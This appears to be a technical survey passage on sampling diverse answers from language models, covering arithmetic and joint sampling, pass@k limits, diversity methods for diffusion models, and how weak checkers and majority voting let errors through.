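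With three draws per question, DAST's coverage on ProtoQA was 2 to 4 percentage points higher than that of independent draws on four small models. It beat plain arithmetic sampling by at most 0.33 points, and the difference was larger than the statistical uncertainty on only two of the models. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the even spacing used in arithmetic sampling, which Vilnis and colleagues had already introduced. The ProtoQA score counts only matches with people's answers, so it doesn't measure whether wrong answers appeared in more of the batches.

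Sato also proves that an answer with probability $p$ is certain to appear once $K \ge 1/p$. For example, an answer with a 5% probability appears in every batch of twenty, compared with 64% of batches of twenty independent draws. The proof uses only the even spacing, so it applies to arithmetic sampling with any vocabulary order. An answer with a probability of one in a million may still need a million draws.

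Joint drawing removes only the repetition that comes from chance, and it never makes a rare answer more probable. GPT-4o gave 42 for 78% of its random numbers, so seven or eight of ten evenly spaced draws from that distribution would still be 42. Making the answers more varied than that requires changing the distribution itself.

### How much joint drawing can gain

The usual measure of whether a batch contains something useful is pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is correct with probability $p$ and the draws are independent, pass@$k$ is $1-(1-p)^k$. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *QuasiMoTTo*, show that no method that keeps the marginal distribution can exceed

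$$\text{pass@}k \le \min(1, kp)$$

If each of $k$ draws has probability $p$ of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct can't exceed $kp$. When $kp$ is at most 1, joint draws reach this limit if no two are ever correct together. For a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, ten independent draws include a correct answer 65% of the time, and ten joint draws could do so every time. If the model solves the problem only 0.1% of the time, even ten perfectly coordinated draws include a correct answer only 1% of the time.

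By the same inequality, a jointly drawn batch of ten answers, each with a 1% chance of error, contains an error at most 10% of the time, compared with 9.6% for independent draws. Joint drawing can therefore lower the chance of an error-free batch only slightly when errors are rare and batches are small.

Li and colleagues tested evenly spaced draws on arithmetic puzzles, mazes, sudoku and puzzles about patterns in rows of coloured cells. Pass@$k$ came close to the theoretical limit and matched that of independent sampling with 25–47% fewer draws. The models were small, with at most 2 billion parameters, and the answers were short. In a long solution, different opening words can lead to the same approach, so spacing the draws by wording may help less. Li and colleagues say that extending the method to long reasoning would require defining coverage by meaning.

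Researchers also have to calculate pass@$k$ differently for joint draws. Normally they draw a larger batch and calculate the share of all groups of $k$ answers that contain a correct one. But most groups taken from an evenly spaced batch aren't evenly spaced, so this wouldn't estimate pass@$k$ for $k$ evenly spaced answers. Li and colleagues instead use only evenly spaced subsets, such as every second answer.

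### Pushing answers away from one another

A diffusion language model starts with a text in which every token is hidden and fills in tokens over many steps, so a program can compare and coordinate whole drafts while the model is still working on them. *Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (Lamont, Walder and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ODD that does this. At each step, ODD summarises each draft by the tokens it contains or is likely to contain, then changes the draft's token scores to move it away from the drafts before it in the batch. The changes are larger for drafts in which the model is more confident, to avoid encouraging incoherent text.

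Unlike arithmetic sampling, ODD changes the marginal distribution of every draft after the first, so it can make a rare answer more probable but can also make an individual answer worse. Lamont and colleagues tested it on 200 GSM8K maths problems and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The table shows pass@16 for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, with ODD at the best of six strengths for each temperature.

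| Temperature | GSM8K, independent | GSM8K, ODD | HumanEval, independent | HumanEval, ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.0% | 79.0% | 19.5% | 41.5% |
| 0.5 | 74.8% | 87.8% | 33.5% | 48.8% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 87.9% | 42.7% | 51.3% |
| 1.5 | 83.4% | 88.6% | 41.8% | 51.6% |
| 2 | 76.5% | 87.5% | 7.7% | 40.2% |

The largest gains come at temperatures where independent sampling works poorly. At temperature 0, for instance, sixteen independent answers are identical, so fifteen are useless. With each method at its best temperature, ODD still gains 5 points on GSM8K and 9 on HumanEval. The standard errors are below one point, so those gains are too large to come from trying six strengths.

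On GSM8K, stronger pushes slightly lowered single-answer accuracy. On HumanEval, moderate pushes raised pass@16 without this loss, which improved the trade-off between single-answer accuracy and coverage.

Lamont and colleagues also pooled 640 answers per problem from all temperatures and runs. On HumanEval, independent sampling solved 110 problems at least once, while ODD solved up to 129. On GSM8K, independent sampling solved 198 of the 200 problems, slightly more than ODD did at any strength. ODD's only advantage there was finding solutions sooner. Some of the 198 may be lucky guesses, because the test checks only the final number.

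Pushing too hard for variety damages the text. *D5P4* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) generates several versions of each draft at every step and keeps a set that is both likely and varied. As the weight on variety increased, text quality stayed steady at first, then fell sharply. The method delayed this drop compared with raising the temperature, but didn't prevent it.

Pass@$k$ can also rise without coordination between answers. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More to Solve More*, steered a diffusion language model away from redundancy within each text and raised pass@32 on HumanEval from 41.1% to 55.8%.

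### Why a good checker rewards variety

A batch with fifteen wrong answers and one right one counts as a success under pass@16, but a user needs some way to find the right one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, divides the chance of success into two factors, the chance that a correct answer exists in the batch and the chance of selecting it if it does. Suppose each answer is correct with probability $p$, and a checker accepts right answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. If the program draws $N$ independent answers and returns a random one from those the checker accepts, its chance of success is

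$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right], \qquad a = \tau p, \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p)$$

The bracket is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer. The fraction $a/s$ is the share of accepted answers that are right, and more draws can't raise it.

For a single problem with independent draws, variety has no value of its own in this formula, and lowering $p$ always lowers the chance of success. Variety helps when it lets the model occasionally solve problems it would otherwise never solve. Suppose that at a low temperature, a model always solves one problem and never solves another. At a higher temperature, it solves the first 60% of the time and the second 20%. Its average accuracy on a single attempt falls from 50% to 40%. With sixteen attempts and a checker that accepts every right answer, the averages over the two problems are as follows.

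| Share of wrong answers that the checker accepts | Low temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 54% |
| All | 50% | 40% |

The less accurate setting solves almost twice as many problems as the more accurate one when a perfect checker picks out the correct answers, but without an effective checker it only lowers accuracy. A checker can help in this way because it uses information that a cutoff on token probabilities doesn't.

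Real problems also differ greatly in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and repeating the same few approaches doesn't help with those.

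### Checks that let errors through

Majority voting is a poor substitute for a checker. With many attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives at least one correct answer to 98% of MATH problems, but voting selects a correct answer for only about 43%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that votes converge on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. Voting therefore discards the rare correct answers that a more varied batch adds.

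Language models that judge answers tend to make the same mistakes as one another. On a set of 500 MATH problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges that Iyengar studied. Taking a majority of several judgements made accepted answers more likely to be wrong on that set, but not on GPQA's science questions.

Programmers check code by running tests, but *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that tests are less comprehensive than proof checkers. To measure how many faulty programs get through, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan ran a much larger set of tests on programs that had passed the original HumanEval tests (*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, 2024). Weaker models' programs failed the larger set more often. For some models, even an unlimited number of attempts filtered by the original tests would be less accurate than a single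 attempt by GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts when accepting a faulty program does harm. It was often below ten, even when they ignored the compute needed to generate programs, because problems that need many attempts are usually hard, and a program that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be faulty. When a faulty program does more harm than a correct one does good, the best number of attempts for a weak model can be zero.

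*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) calls this effect false-positive amplification. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If a model solves a problem half the time, only about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, about half of them are wrong. So a weak check is least trustworthy on the hard problems where variety is most useful.

Stories and jokes have no equivalent of a test suite, so a person or a model usually has to choose the best of a varied batch. Model judges appear to favour predictable text, so their choices could remove much of the variety that the sampler added.

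### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has checkers that don't accept invalid proofs. In December 2026, OpenAI published six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the proof checker Lean accepted the central theorem, that there is at least one exception, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The check didn't cover the papers' broader results, such as the existence of infinitely many exceptions.

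When such a checker is available, a model can try unusual proofs freely, because an invalid one wastes only computing time. However, a valid proof doesn't guarantee that the formal statement matches the intended problem. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) detect some mismatches by using several candidate answers to the same problem. If a problem has only one answer and Lean accepts proofs of two different ones, the formal statement must differ from the original problem. This test showed that at least 6.1% of the formal statements in their collection of competition problems were mistranslated, but it can't detect a mistranslation when the model proves only one answer.
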